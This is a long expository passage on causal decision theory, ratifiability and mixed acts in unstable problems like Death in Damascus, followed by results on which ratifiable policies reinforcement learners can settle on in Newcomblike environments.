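The man in the asymmetric Death in Damascus, if he trusts Death's book completely, stops deliberating with a credence of 2/3 that he will go to Aleppo. He still has to go or stay. We might say that he has settled on a mixture of two parts Aleppo to one part Damascus, but the expected utilities give him no reason to carry out that mixture. At the resting point his probability that Death is in Aleppo is also 2/3, so each city is worth 20/3, or about 6.67. A mixed act that sends him to Aleppo with probability p is then worth

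p × 20/3 + (1 − p) × 20/3 = 20/3

whatever p is, as long as the chance process tells him nothing about where Death is. Going for certain, staying for certain, tossing a fair coin and mixing two to one are equally good.

### A device, an indecision or a prediction

Philosophers have understood the 2/3 in three ways. One is as the probability set on a chance device, such as a wheel that sends the man to Aleppo two times in three. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the man may not need a wheel. If he has reasoned his way to the resting point, and reasons his way back whenever he notices he has drifted from it, he can act as the chance device himself. If he then has to choose at once, or chooses on a whim, his own tendencies determine the probability of each act.

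In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) doubts that people have anything like this in their heads. He adds that a real device would change the problem, because each setting of its dial would be another act to choose from.

The 2/3 could also describe indecision, as it does for Skyrms. In Joyce's version, an act's equilibrium probability measures how strongly the agent is motivated to do it. The man can lean two to one toward Aleppo while thinking the cities equally good. Joyce's agent believes that people with its motives do the act with that probability, but it need not believe this of itself. Joyce took the idea from Aumann's account of games, in which the probabilities in one player's mixed strategy are the other players' degrees of belief about what she will do. He accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because a person deciding alone has no other player.

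Arntzenius tentatively treats the 2/3 as a prediction. On his view, to make a mixed decision is only to have certain credences about one's own acts at the end of deliberation. People can then use decision theory to work out what to expect themselves to do, but not to evaluate those acts, which he admits is odd.

The man can carry out a mixture only if he uses a chance device. If the 2/3 instead represents indecision or a prediction, it describes his state of mind just before he does one thing or the other.

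### Decisions without foreseeable regret

Arntzenius starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Suppose a friend shares all her opinions and desires, then learns something more that he is not allowed to tell her. She should still take his advice. Her later self is like this friend, because she will know more then than she does now, so she should not make a choice that she expects her later self to reject.

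He applies the maxim to another of Andy Egan's cases, the Psychopath Button. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. Pressing would be evidence that raises this chance to 90%, and not pressing would lower it to zero. At the start, pressing has a causal value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Once he has decided to press, its value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, and he regrets the decision. If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, so pressing would be worth 10 and he regrets that decision too.

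Arntzenius has Johnny end deliberation in equilibrium. The acts tie when his probability of being a psychopath is 1/11, which corresponds to a credence of 10/99, or about 10%, that he will press. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but pressing would then still be worth 1.) Neither act then looks better, so Johnny has no reason to revise his opinion of what he will do. Arntzenius adds that if a problem has several equilibria, an ideally rational person is in one that no other equilibrium beats. With the Nice Demon, that means being certain of the act that yields 2.

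This removes regret about the credences, but Johnny must still press the button or leave it alone. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, notes that the regret may return when he acts. If Johnny finds himself pressing, he has strong evidence that he is a psychopath, even if he was only 10% confident beforehand that he would press. Arntzenius's theory applies only to the credences, so it can't be used to judge whether pressing was a mistake.

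### Any tied act will do

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) defends his view that an agent may do either act once the two acts tie. He returns to Murder Lesion, Egan's case about whether to shoot a king, with different numbers. The lesion, which makes people shoot and miss, is present in 20% of the population. Of those with it, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0.

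At the start, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Joyce compares an agent who shoots on this basis to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the face-down card she already has. The player can calculate the odds without looking, but she should not act on them when she can simply look. The agent in Murder Lesion can also learn more before she acts, just by noticing that shooting currently looks better to her.

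With these numbers, the acts tie when her probability of having the lesion is 25%. At that point, Joyce allows her to pick either act or to decide between them by tossing a coin of any bias.

He denies that the regret she can foresee should count against shooting. Someone who is about to eat a very hot pepper, and hears from an expert that he will regret it, should put it down. The warning tells him something about the pepper that lowers the expected utility of eating it. In Murder Lesion, the present values already include what each decision would reveal. Suppose the agent keeps fixed what each act indicates about the lesion. Her credence in shooting at the tie is then 9/28, or about 0.32. Supposing she shoots, her probability of having the lesion would be 2/3 and shooting would be worth −16.7. Supposing she refrains, the probability would be 1/19 and shooting would be worth 7.9. The average,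 weighted by her credences, is

9/28 × (−16.7) + 19/28 × 7.9 = 0

which is what refraining is worth. An extra penalty for regret would count the same evidence twice.

Joyce also asks whether the agent's regret would be warranted, meaning that she would still feel it if she knew all the facts. At the tie, she thinks there is a 25% chance that she has the lesion and would be right to regret shooting, and a 75% chance that she lacks it and would be right to regret refraining. She would lose 30 by shooting and missing, and 10 by passing up a successful shot, so the expected loss is 7.5 either way.

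Many people share Egan's intuition that shooting is irrational. Joyce suspects that they favour refraining because it seems to preserve the status quo, so he tests this by changing the story. The king is now about to kill ten innocent people, so refraining is worth −10, a hit 0 and a miss −40. The differences between the outcomes are unchanged, but some people no longer feel comfortable refraining. Joyce keeps to his answer even if 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and 99.9% of people without it refrain, in which case nearly all shooters miss but nearly all who refrain pass up an easy shot. His answer will seem wrong to anyone who thinks that the evidence from one's own act should count directly, as it does in EDT.

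Joyce's answer does not depend on the agent's exact credences at the tie, but a theory on which she should carry out the corresponding mixture does, and the payoffs do not determine those credences. If she keeps fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, her credence in shooting at the tie is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275 rather than 0.32. In the version described earlier, where 30% have the lesion and a miss is worth −10, the same assumption changes the credence from 0.6 to 0.4. Joyce preferred this assumption and concluded that a rational agent would lean toward refraining. He acknowledged that he had no principled argument against the alternative.

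### Acting before the tie

Armendt adds no requirement to CDT, so his advice depends on when deliberation stops. In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, an agent that must act at once should shoot. If it instead deliberates until it is 50% confident that it will shoot, and its probabilities of having the lesion given each act stay fixed, its overall probability of having the lesion is about 36%. Shooting then has an expected utility of about −4.4, so the agent should refrain. If it deliberates until shooting and refraining have equal expected utility, it may do either.

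Armendt thinks Egan's objection confuses two stages of deliberation. CDT recommends shooting on the basis of the agent's initial beliefs, but Egan judges this recommendation by the beliefs the agent has after deciding to shoot, when CDT recommends refraining. Armendt attributes the intuition that only refraining is rational to stopping after one step. With one more step, the agent would expect to refrain, conclude that it probably lacks the lesion and prefer to shoot.

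Armendt's practical advice for such problems is to "just pick". An agent that can see that its deliberation would end in a tie does not need to calculate the equilibrium credences, which can be hard when the payoffs are uneven. He thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could accept this shortcut.

Picking one of the tied acts may be hard, however. Plommer imagines someone in the Psychopath Button case whose hand begins to move toward the button. His credence that he will press rises above the equilibrium level, so not pressing now looks better. To press at all, he must either keep his old credences until it is too late to stop, which Plommer finds implausible, or go through with an act he now thinks is worse, which Plommer finds puzzling. Joyce holds that an agent that can still change its mind will return to the tie, and that one that can't must rely on the beliefs it had when it chose.

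### Mixing to secure a ratifiable option

A mixed act that the agent has no reason to revise would avoid this trouble, at least until the device gives its result. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest causal value, and he counts mixed acts as options. He assumes that Death can foresee which mixture the man will use, but not its result.

On this assumption, mixing 2/3 to 1/3 is ratifiable, because if the man uses that mixture, Death is in Aleppo with probability 2/3 and no other act is worth more. Tossing a fair coin is not ratifiable, because if he tosses one, Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going to Aleppo for certain would be worth 7.5, compared with 6.25 for the coin.

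Harper used the same approach to answer Reed Richter's objection to CDT. Two partners choose separately, and each expects the other to choose as he does. Each gets 10 if both choose the first act, loses 1,000 if both choose the second, and gets 100 if they choose differently. Richter thought it obvious that they should choose the first act, but that act is not ratifiable, because a partner who expects the other to choose it would rather choose the second. Harper answered that each should choose the first act with a probability of about 0.924. If both do this, each gets 16.8 on average rather than 10.

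Mixing also helps with the objection that ratifiability can require a bad act. In Harper's version of Skyrms's example, an agent picks one of three shells and keeps what is under it. A very good predictor has placed the money as follows:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Pick shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Pick shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

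Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure choice. Picking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and is worth about $73. Harper's rule selects this mixture unless the agent begins almost certain that the predictor expected shell 1.

Whether mixing helps in Murder Lesion depends on what using a chance device indicates about the lesion. Suppose the agent sets a device to shoot with probability 9/28. If her decision carries the evidence of each act, weighted by that act's chance, her probability of having the lesion becomes 9/28 × 2/3 + 19/28 × 1/19 = 25%. All the options are then worth the same, so the mixture is ratifiable. But if using a device indicates nothing about the lesion, an agent who has not yet deliberated still puts the probability at 20%. Shooting for certain is then worth 2 and the mixture only about 0.64, so the mixture is not ratifiable.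 Joyce made the same point in his earlier treatment of the case.

Halpern proved that a ratifiable act always exists if the agent can use any mixture of a finite set of acts and two conditions hold. First, in each state, a mixture must lead to the outcomes of its component acts with the corresponding probabilities, so randomising carries no penalty. Second, the evidence that a mixture provides about the state must be the average of the evidence from its component acts, weighted by the same probabilities. The second condition fails for the agent whose use of a device provides no evidence about the lesion.

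### What the predictor can see

If Death foresees only the probabilities, going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 averages 20/3 wherever Death is, compared with 5 for always going.

In this problem the ratifiable mixture also has the highest average payoff, but only because escaping is worth 10 in either city. Under Khan's payoffs, which subtract a point for travelling, the two cities have equal causal value when the man goes to Aleppo with probability 0.45, and he then averages 4.5. Going with probability 0.475 would raise his average slightly, to about 4.51, but that mixture is not ratifiable because staying for certain would then have a higher causal value.

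If Death also knows the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices, he can foresee where the man will go, so the man never escapes. The man gets 5 when the device sends him to Aleppo and 0 when it doesn't, so the 2/3 mixture averages 10/3. Paul Weirich described a Death who notices that the man has randomised, abandons his appointments and finds him wherever he is, without needing to foresee the result. The average is the same, and a fine of 4 for randomising would make the mixture worse than always staying in Damascus.

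| | Always Aleppo | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | Always Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death foresees only the probabilities | 5 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Death foresees the result | 5 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Death foresees the result and fines randomisers 4 | 5 | −0.67 | 0 |

Plommer argues that Arntzenius and others overlooked the difference between foreseeing the probabilities and foreseeing the result. He compares a mixed act to a bet on two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But someone who agrees to bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog, is sure to lose, because the brothers belong to the same species. Averaging the values of the two bets misses this because Tom's species, which determines which bet is made, is correlated with Tim's.

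The same correlation makes mixing fail against a predictor who foresees the result. Suppose the agent is going to do A with probability p and B otherwise. The mixture M is then worth

U(M | M) = p U(A | A) + (1 − p) U(B | B)

but doing A for certain would be worth

U(A | M) = p U(A | A) + (1 − p) U(A | B)

When neither act is ratifiable, U(A | B) is greater than U(B | B), so A is better than the mixture. By the same argument, B is better too, so the mixture isn't ratifiable either. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, the 2/3 mixture is worth 3.33, while either city is worth 6.67.

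Plommer's numbers for the Psychopath Button show how large the difference can be. The agent would be 95% confident of being a psychopath if he pressed the button and 5% confident if he did not. Pressing and not pressing both have an expected value of 0 when his credence that he will press is 1/22. But a device that presses with this probability has an expected value of about −4.3, because if it does press, he is probably a psychopath.

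It may seem strange that a coin toss could be correlated with someone's mental health. Plommer replies that if the device broke the correlation, pressing would no longer be evidence of being a psychopath, contrary to the description of the case. This reply is convincing only if the description covers presses caused by a device, which is unclear in Egan's story. Plommer's reading is more natural for a predictor like Death, whom nobody is supposed to escape.

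If he is right, Harper's solution works only against predictors with limited foresight. Joyce can still permit either pure act at the tie, but not every mixture of them. Arntzenius's equilibrium credences remain correct as predictions, but the man who uses a randomizing device to choose with those probabilities does worse than he would by simply going to Aleppo.

A device whose result Death can't foresee raises a different problem for Joyce. Suppose Death foresees any choice the man makes himself, and a device set to 2/3 costs 1 to use. A man who pays averages 5.67, while a man who just picks a city gets at most 5. Yet CDT never recommends paying, because whatever probability the man gives to Death being in Aleppo, at least one city has a causal value of 6.67 or more without the fee. A defender of CDT can compare the men who pay to one-boxers, who also end up richer, but paying to become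 unpredictable seems much more sensible than turning down the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Arif Ahmed published a counterexample to Joyce's treatment of unstable cases in 2014, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that this counterexample reveals a general defect in the dependency hypotheses that CDT uses.

When a predictor reacts to randomising itself, there may be no ratifiable option. In Halpern's example, an agent chooses between a red and a blue box, and a predictor has put $1,000 in the one it expects the agent not to choose. Tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable act. But if the predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomise, then randomising is evidence that the money is in the red box. Choosing red for certain therefore looks better than randomising, and nothing is ratifiable. An agent that chose red with probability 0.99 would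 still get $990 on average, so an unratifiable option can be very profitable.

Even a small fee for randomising can have this effect. Halpern mentions a version of rock-paper-scissors that charges players a fee for randomising and has no equilibrium, however small the fee. He thinks such fees are realistic because randomising takes mental effort, so he rejects Harper's view that problems without a ratifiable act are pathological. Arntzenius excludes predictors that treat the slightest uncertainty differently from certainty. He thinks the laws of nature are probably continuous, in which case no physical predictor could react so abruptly to an agent's credences. His argument would not exclude a predictor that detects whether a program calls a random number generator, since calling one is a difference in what the program does.

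### Agents that draw their actions

A learning agent samples its actions from its policy, so the 2/3 is the setting of a chance device, not a state of indecision. It is a prediction only in the sense that anyone who can read the policy can use it to forecast the agent's actions.

This largely removes the puzzle about carrying out the mixture. In each round the program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and goes to Aleppo if the number is below 2/3. It can do this without a reason to prefer the mixture to either city, and it follows the draw unless someone has programmed it to reconsider afterward.

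Where the learner settles still depends on what the predictor can access. If the predictor has the random seed as well as the source code, the program gets 5 whenever it goes to Aleppo and 0 whenever it stays. A learner that favours actions with higher rewards will then learn to go every time. The deliberating man can't settle on going, because he considers what staying would have been worth with Death in Aleppo, an outcome the learner never observes.

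If the predictor sees only the policy, the learner must be able to hold its probabilities steady while its action values tie. When it goes with probability 2/3, both cities yield 20/3 on average, so the rewards favour neither. If that probability drifts up to 0.7, staying yields 7 and going yields 6.5, so the learner has a reason to move back. This helps only if the learner responds to small differences in value with small changes in its policy.

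Some algorithms can't settle on a mixed intention. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate will go to the same city every time if its estimates are 6.7 and 6.6, and the predictor will adjust to that. A rule that calculates the probabilities from the two estimates alone, and treats the actions alike, gives each city a probability of 1/2 when the estimates are equal, but at 1/2 going to Aleppo is worth more than staying. To remain at 2/3, a learner has to store its probabilities separately from its estimates, so that it can keep favouring Aleppo when the estimates are equal.

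## Why value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies

A program that has learned to go to Aleppo two times in three will keep doing so only while the two cities give the same average reward. If one city's average were higher, the program would eventually learn this and change its policy. Bell and colleagues generalized this observation, proving that under conditions many common learning algorithms meet, an algorithm can settle only on a ratifiable policy. That policy may be the best available, as in the asymmetric Death in Damascus, or the worst, as in Newcomb's problem.

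### Learning action values

A value-based learner keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. (Researchers usually call situations "states", but unlike the states of decision theory, these are visible to the learner.) In the best-known method, Q-learning, the learner takes an action, receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and replaces the old estimate with

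(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

The problems in this section have a single situation and γ = 0, so the formula reduces to (1 − α) Q(a) + αr. If the estimate is 6, the reward is 15 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 6.9. If α is 1/n on the nth use of an action, the estimate is the average of the rewards received for that action.

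The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never discover that another action was better, so most rules include some exploration. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, in proportion to

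e^(Q(a)/τ)

where τ is called the temperature. With estimates of 6 and 5, it takes the better-looking action with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied learners that explore less and less but never stop. Such a learner takes every action infinitely often, yet the probability that it takes the action with the highest estimate approaches 1. A learner meets both conditions if it explores with probability ε = c/n on its nth visit to a situation, with c between 0 and 1. If ε fell as 1/n², the learner would explore only finitely many times. A softmax learner's temperature must also fall slowly, roughly as 1/ln n.

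Singh and colleagues proved that in an ordinary environment, whose rules do not depend on the policy, this is enough for the estimates to converge to the correct values and the policy to an optimal one, provided the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. Their main result is for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action it actually takes next instead of the one that looks best.

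### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model of an ordinary environment is the Markov decision process. It specifies a set of situations, a set of actions, and how the reward and the probability of each next situation depend on the current situation and the action taken. In the Newcomblike decision process of Bell and colleagues, these rewards and probabilities can also depend directly on the policy π, the probabilities with which the learner chooses each action.

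The action value q_π(a | s) is the true expected reward, including discounted future rewards, of taking a in situation s while the policy is π. The model defines it even for actions that π never takes. For example, two-boxing has an action value of 15 under the policy of always one-boxing, because the predictor fills the box in response to that policy.

Action values can also depend on the policy in an ordinary environment, because the learner's later actions affect its later rewards. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 to a learner that never explores. If half of the learner's actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because the first leads to a situation where a random mistake loses a lot of reward. The environment stays the same in this example, whereas in a Newcomblike process a change of policy can change the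 reward for the same action in the same situation.

Two standard facts about Markov decision processes can fail in Newcomblike problems. Every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, but in the symmetric Death in Damascus the only optimal policy is to pick each city half the time. The Bellman optimality equation, which Q-learning is designed to solve, requires an optimal policy to be worth as much as the best action available under it, but in Newcomb's problem the optimal policy earns 10, while two-boxing under that policy is worth 15.

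A Newcomblike process resembles a game in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond. Game theory assumes the others respond in their own best interest, whereas a Newcomblike process allows any response. Bell and colleagues think this suits agents such as human drivers, who often do not reason carefully about rare crashes.

### How deliberation corresponds to learning

Learning in a Newcomblike process has a counterpart for each part of deliberation:

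| Deliberating agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|
| Act credence | Policy |
| Causal expected utility at that credence | Action value under that policy |
| Law of motion for credences | Learning rule |
| Deliberational equilibrium | Limit policy |

If the predictor is perfect, the second row is an exact match. In Death in Damascus, the causal value that the man calculates for each city at a given credence equals what a learner earns there on average if it goes to Aleppo with that probability.

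Jeffrey's distinction between deciding and doing also has an analogue in the learner. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. When a learner that nearly always takes one box explores by taking both, the predictor still expects it to take one. The learner therefore observes the value of two-boxing given that it has decided to one-box, which is what the ratifiability test requires.

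The correspondence has limits, however. The man in Damascus can calculate the value of both cities because he knows how Death makes predictions. The learner has no model of Death and can estimate a city's value only by going there. Each trip gives a noisy reward, such as 0 or 10, so the learner must average the rewards from many trips. It also suffers the consequences of its mistakes while learning, because every trip is real.

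Another difference is that the man recalculates the values from his current credence, while the learner's estimates include rewards from earlier policies. If it has recently switched from one-boxing to two-boxing, its estimate for two-boxing may still reflect payments of 15 that it can no longer expect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for programs that learn while other players are also learning. Their estimates average over the others' changing behaviour, so they are not the values of any fixed game. A learner's estimates reliably describe a single environment only once its policy has nearly stopped changing. The man's deliberation and the learner's training are therefore more alike in where they can end than in how they get there.

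### The learner's loss in Newcomb's problem

If a policy takes one box with probability x, one-boxing is worth 10x and two-boxing 5 + 10x, while the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5x. A learner that has accurate estimates and becomes greedy must therefore lower x, whatever its current value, and its average reward falls as x does. It can settle only on always taking both boxes, which earns 5, whereas always taking one box would have earned 10.

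A softmax learner illustrates the decline. If its estimates are accurate, they differ by 5, so its probability of one-boxing is 1/(1 + e^(5/τ)). As the temperature falls, it earns less:

| Temperature | Probability of one-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 6.89 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 6.34 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5.38 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 5.03 |

In an ordinary environment, cooling would help a learner with accurate estimates, because the learner would choose the worse action less often. Here, choosing that action still earns 5 less in that round, but a policy that sometimes chooses it makes the predictor more likely to fill the box.

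We can separate these two effects. If q₁ and q₂ are the action values, the average reward of the policy is J = xq₁ + (1 − x)q₂. A small increase in x changes it at the rate

dJ/dx = [q₁ − q₂] + [xq₁′ + (1 − x)q₂′]

where q₁′ and q₂′ are the rates at which the action values change with x. The first bracket is the gain from taking one action more often with the prediction held fixed. The second is the gain from the predictor's response. In Newcomb's problem they are −5 and +10, so one-boxing more often raises the average reward by 5 for each unit of x. A value-based learner compares q₁ with q₂, and so responds only to the first bracket.

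The same formula shows why the learner does better in the asymmetric Death in Damascus. If x is now the probability of going to Aleppo, both brackets equal 10 − 15x. Both are zero at x = 2/3, so the ratifiable policy is also optimal. With Khan's payoffs, the brackets are 9 − 20x and 10 − 20x, which are never zero at the same x, so the ratifiable value of x, 0.45, is slightly below the optimal value, 0.475.

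The predictor's accuracy matters too. Aryal and colleagues model a predictor that reads the policy imperfectly. If its accuracy is a, it expects one-boxing with probability (2a − 1)x + (1 − a). With the small payoffs, the average reward is then

15 − 10a + (20a − 15)x

Two-boxing is still worth 5 more than one-boxing under any given policy, so it remains the only policy the learner can settle on. It is also the optimal policy when the accuracy a is below 75%, the threshold at which an evidential agent switches to one-boxing. At 90% accuracy, the learner can settle only on two-boxing, which earns 6, although one-boxing would earn 9.

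Bell and colleagues see Newcomb's problem as a simple version of their self-driving car example, with two-boxing corresponding to careful driving. A car that learned only by comparing its own days of careful driving with its days of aggressive driving could settle on careful driving for the same reason.

### The limit must be strongly ratifiable

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest action value under that policy. The only such policy in Newcomb's problem is to always take both boxes, and the only one in Death in Damascus is the policy that gives both cities the same action value.

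Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every situation that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions:

- The learner becomes greedy. For any margin, however small, the probability that it takes an action whose estimate is below the highest by more than that margin goes to zero.
- Its estimates become accurate. If the policy converges to some limit, the estimates converge to the true action values under that limit.

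To prove this, suppose the policy converges and some action is worse than the best by an amount d under the limit policy. Since the estimates become accurate, the action's estimate is eventually below the highest by at least d/2. Since the learner becomes greedy, the probability that it takes this action goes to zero, so the limit policy never takes it.

For instance, a learner could not settle on one-boxing with probability 0.6. If it did, its value estimates would approach 6 for taking one box and 11 for taking both, so it would take one box less and less often.

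The second condition can hold even though the environment changes while the learner is gathering its data. If the policy converges and the environment responds continuously, meaning that small enough changes of policy have only small effects, the environment converges too, and the errors from earlier policies fade. Bell and colleagues show that a learner with a table of estimates then satisfies the condition if it uses Q-learning, SARSA or a similar rule, takes every action infinitely often, and has suitable learning rates. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the learner can recover from any early error, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

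The theorem applies to neural networks that estimate action values as well as to tables, provided that the estimates become accurate, which is harder to guarantee for a network.

Whether this result is good for the learner depends on the environment. If the learner plays a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees its policy and replies as well as possible, a policy can be ratifiable only if it gives the learner the best result it can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move equally often. If the learner instead plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself that follows the same policy, the policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. With the two prisoners, the learner can settle only on confessing, and both copies then serve five years instead of one.

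The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy converges. For example, an epsilon-greedy learner can't settle in Death in Damascus because the only ratifiable policy is a mixture that its rule never produces.

### Why a strongly ratifiable policy exists

At least one strongly ratifiable policy exists if the environment responds continuously. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Halpern also used to prove that ratifiable acts exist.

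Take any policy π and suppose that the environment always responds as if the learner followed π, whatever the learner actually does. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which has at least one optimal policy. Let F(π) be the set of its optimal policies. If π belongs to F(π), then π is optimal in the environment it produces, so it is strongly ratifiable.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a π if F meets three conditions. First, F(π) must never be empty, which holds because an ordinary process always has an optimal policy. Second, F(π) must be convex, which here means that mixing optimal actions in any proportions gives another optimal policy. Third, if a sequence of policies approaches π, and a sequence of optimal responses to them approaches a policy λ, then λ must be an optimal response to π. This follows from continuity.

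In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, the best response is to go to Aleppo when y, the probability of going, is below 2/3, and to stay when it is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, every mixture is a best response, including going with probability 2/3. In Newcomb's problem, the best response to every policy is to take both boxes, so taking both boxes is the only policy that is a best response to itself.

A problem may also have several strongly ratifiable policies. In a coordination game from the same paper, the learner plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. The payoffs are like the Nice Demon's: 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Three policies are strongly ratifiable: always a, which earns 2; always b, which earns 1; and a mixture that chooses a with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3. The theorem does not rule out a learner settling on always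 b, even though always a earns more.

Research on performative reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes the environment, uses a closely related condition. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it induces. In a problem with one situation, this is equivalent to strong ratifiability.

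Developers usually look for a stable policy by repeated retraining. They deploy a policy, let the environment respond, train a new policy that is optimal for that response, and deploy the new one. In Newcomb's problem, the first retraining already produces two-boxing, and further retraining changes nothing. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a stable policy can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount that more retraining does not remove. They propose searching for the optimal policy directly, by estimating how changes to a policy affect the reward of the policy as a whole.

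### What limited exploration allows

The argument for strong ratifiability assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. If it stops two-boxing, for instance, its estimate of the value of two-boxing may stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which requires accurate estimates only for actions that the learner takes infinitely often. The limit policy is then at least weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same action value, though actions it never takes could have higher values.

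If two actions both kept a positive probability in the limit, the learner would take each infinitely often and learn their true values. If one were worse than the other, its probability would then fall to zero.

Any policy that always takes the same action, such as always one-boxing, is weakly ratifiable because it has no second action to compare. If a learner never explores, the policy it settles on can depend on its starting estimates. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 8 for one-boxing and 4 for two-boxing. It takes one box, finds 10, raises its estimate for one-boxing, and keeps one-boxing. It never finds out that two-boxing would have paid 15. With the starting estimates reversed, it would keep taking both boxes and receiving 5, because its estimate for two-boxing would never fall below 5 and its estimate for one-boxing would stay at 4.

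Learning without deliberate exploration has worked in practice. Singh and colleagues mention that it produced the best backgammon program of its day and successful systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling lifts.

In models of deliberation, the equilibria of the replicator rule correspond to weakly ratifiable policies, and the equilibria of the Nash map correspond to strongly ratifiable ones. Under the replicator rule, credences stop changing whenever all the acts with positive credence have equal value. Certainty of one-boxing is therefore an equilibrium, because the rule cannot raise the credence of two-boxing from zero. The Nash map can raise a credence from zero, and it stops only when no act is worth more than the status quo.

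### An optimal policy that is not even weakly ratifiable

Less exploration can make the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem a possible limit, but this does not work everywhere. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions. Let x be the probability of the first. The action values are

q(first) = 1 − 100(x − 1/2)²

q(second) = −100(x − 1/2)²

The environment penalizes any departure from an even mixture, and the penalty is the same for both actions. The first action always earns 1 more than the second. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its average reward is x − 100(x − 1/2)², which is highest at x = 101/200, slightly above one half. Beyond that point, the penalty grows faster than the gain from taking the first action more often.

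At this policy, the first action is worth 0.9975 and the second is worth −0.0025. Both have positive probability but unequal values, so the policy is not weakly ratifiable. A greedy learner that kept taking both actions would learn the difference and shift toward the first.

The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take the first action, which earns −24, while the optimal policy earns 0.5025. Without enough exploration, the learner could also settle on always taking the second action, which earns −25. This failure is more serious than the one in Newcomb's problem, because a learner covered by these theorems cannot settle on the optimal policy, whatever its starting estimates or exploration schedule.

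### Rewards that jump

These results mostly assume that the environment responds continuously to the learner's policy. Bell and colleagues think this is often realistic. Even a predictor with the learner's source code might not be able to work out the exact probabilities of its actions, but it could estimate them by running the program many times. Its forecasts would then change gradually with the policy.

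Without continuity, there may be no strongly ratifiable policy and no optimal one. Halpern's example of the red and blue boxes shows both problems if we treat it as a learning environment. The predictor puts $1,000 in the box it expects the learner not to choose, but if the learner randomizes, it puts the money in the red box. No policy is therefore ratifiable. If p is the probability of choosing red, the average reward in dollars is 1,000p when p is below 1, and zero when p is 1. A learner can get as close to $1,000 as it likes but can't reach it, so no policy is optimal.

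A learner that keeps exploring still does well here. Since it always gives blue some small probability, the money is in the red box every time. Its estimates approach $1,000 for red and zero for blue, so p approaches 1 and the policy converges to always choosing red, which is not ratifiable. This does not contradict the theorem, because the estimates are not accurate in the limit. Red is worth nothing under the policy of always choosing red, but its estimated value approaches $1,000 because the learner never quite follows that policy.

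A jump can also prevent a learner from finding a good policy. Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 if the policy takes it with certainty and 0 otherwise, while action B always gives 1. Always taking A is both optimal and strongly ratifiable. But a learner that keeps exploring never receives the 10, so it learns to take B.

If the predictor in the box example has to sample the policy, the expected value of each box is again continuous in the policy. Suppose the predictor draws ten choices and puts the money in the blue box only if all ten are red. If the policy chooses red with probability p, this happens with probability p¹⁰, so the boxes are equally good when p¹⁰ = 1/2, or p ≈ 0.93. That policy is ratifiable and earns $500 on average. The optimal policy chooses red with probability of about 0.80 and earns about $736. Continuity therefore ensures that a ratifiable policy exists, but that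 policy can earn much less than the optimal one.

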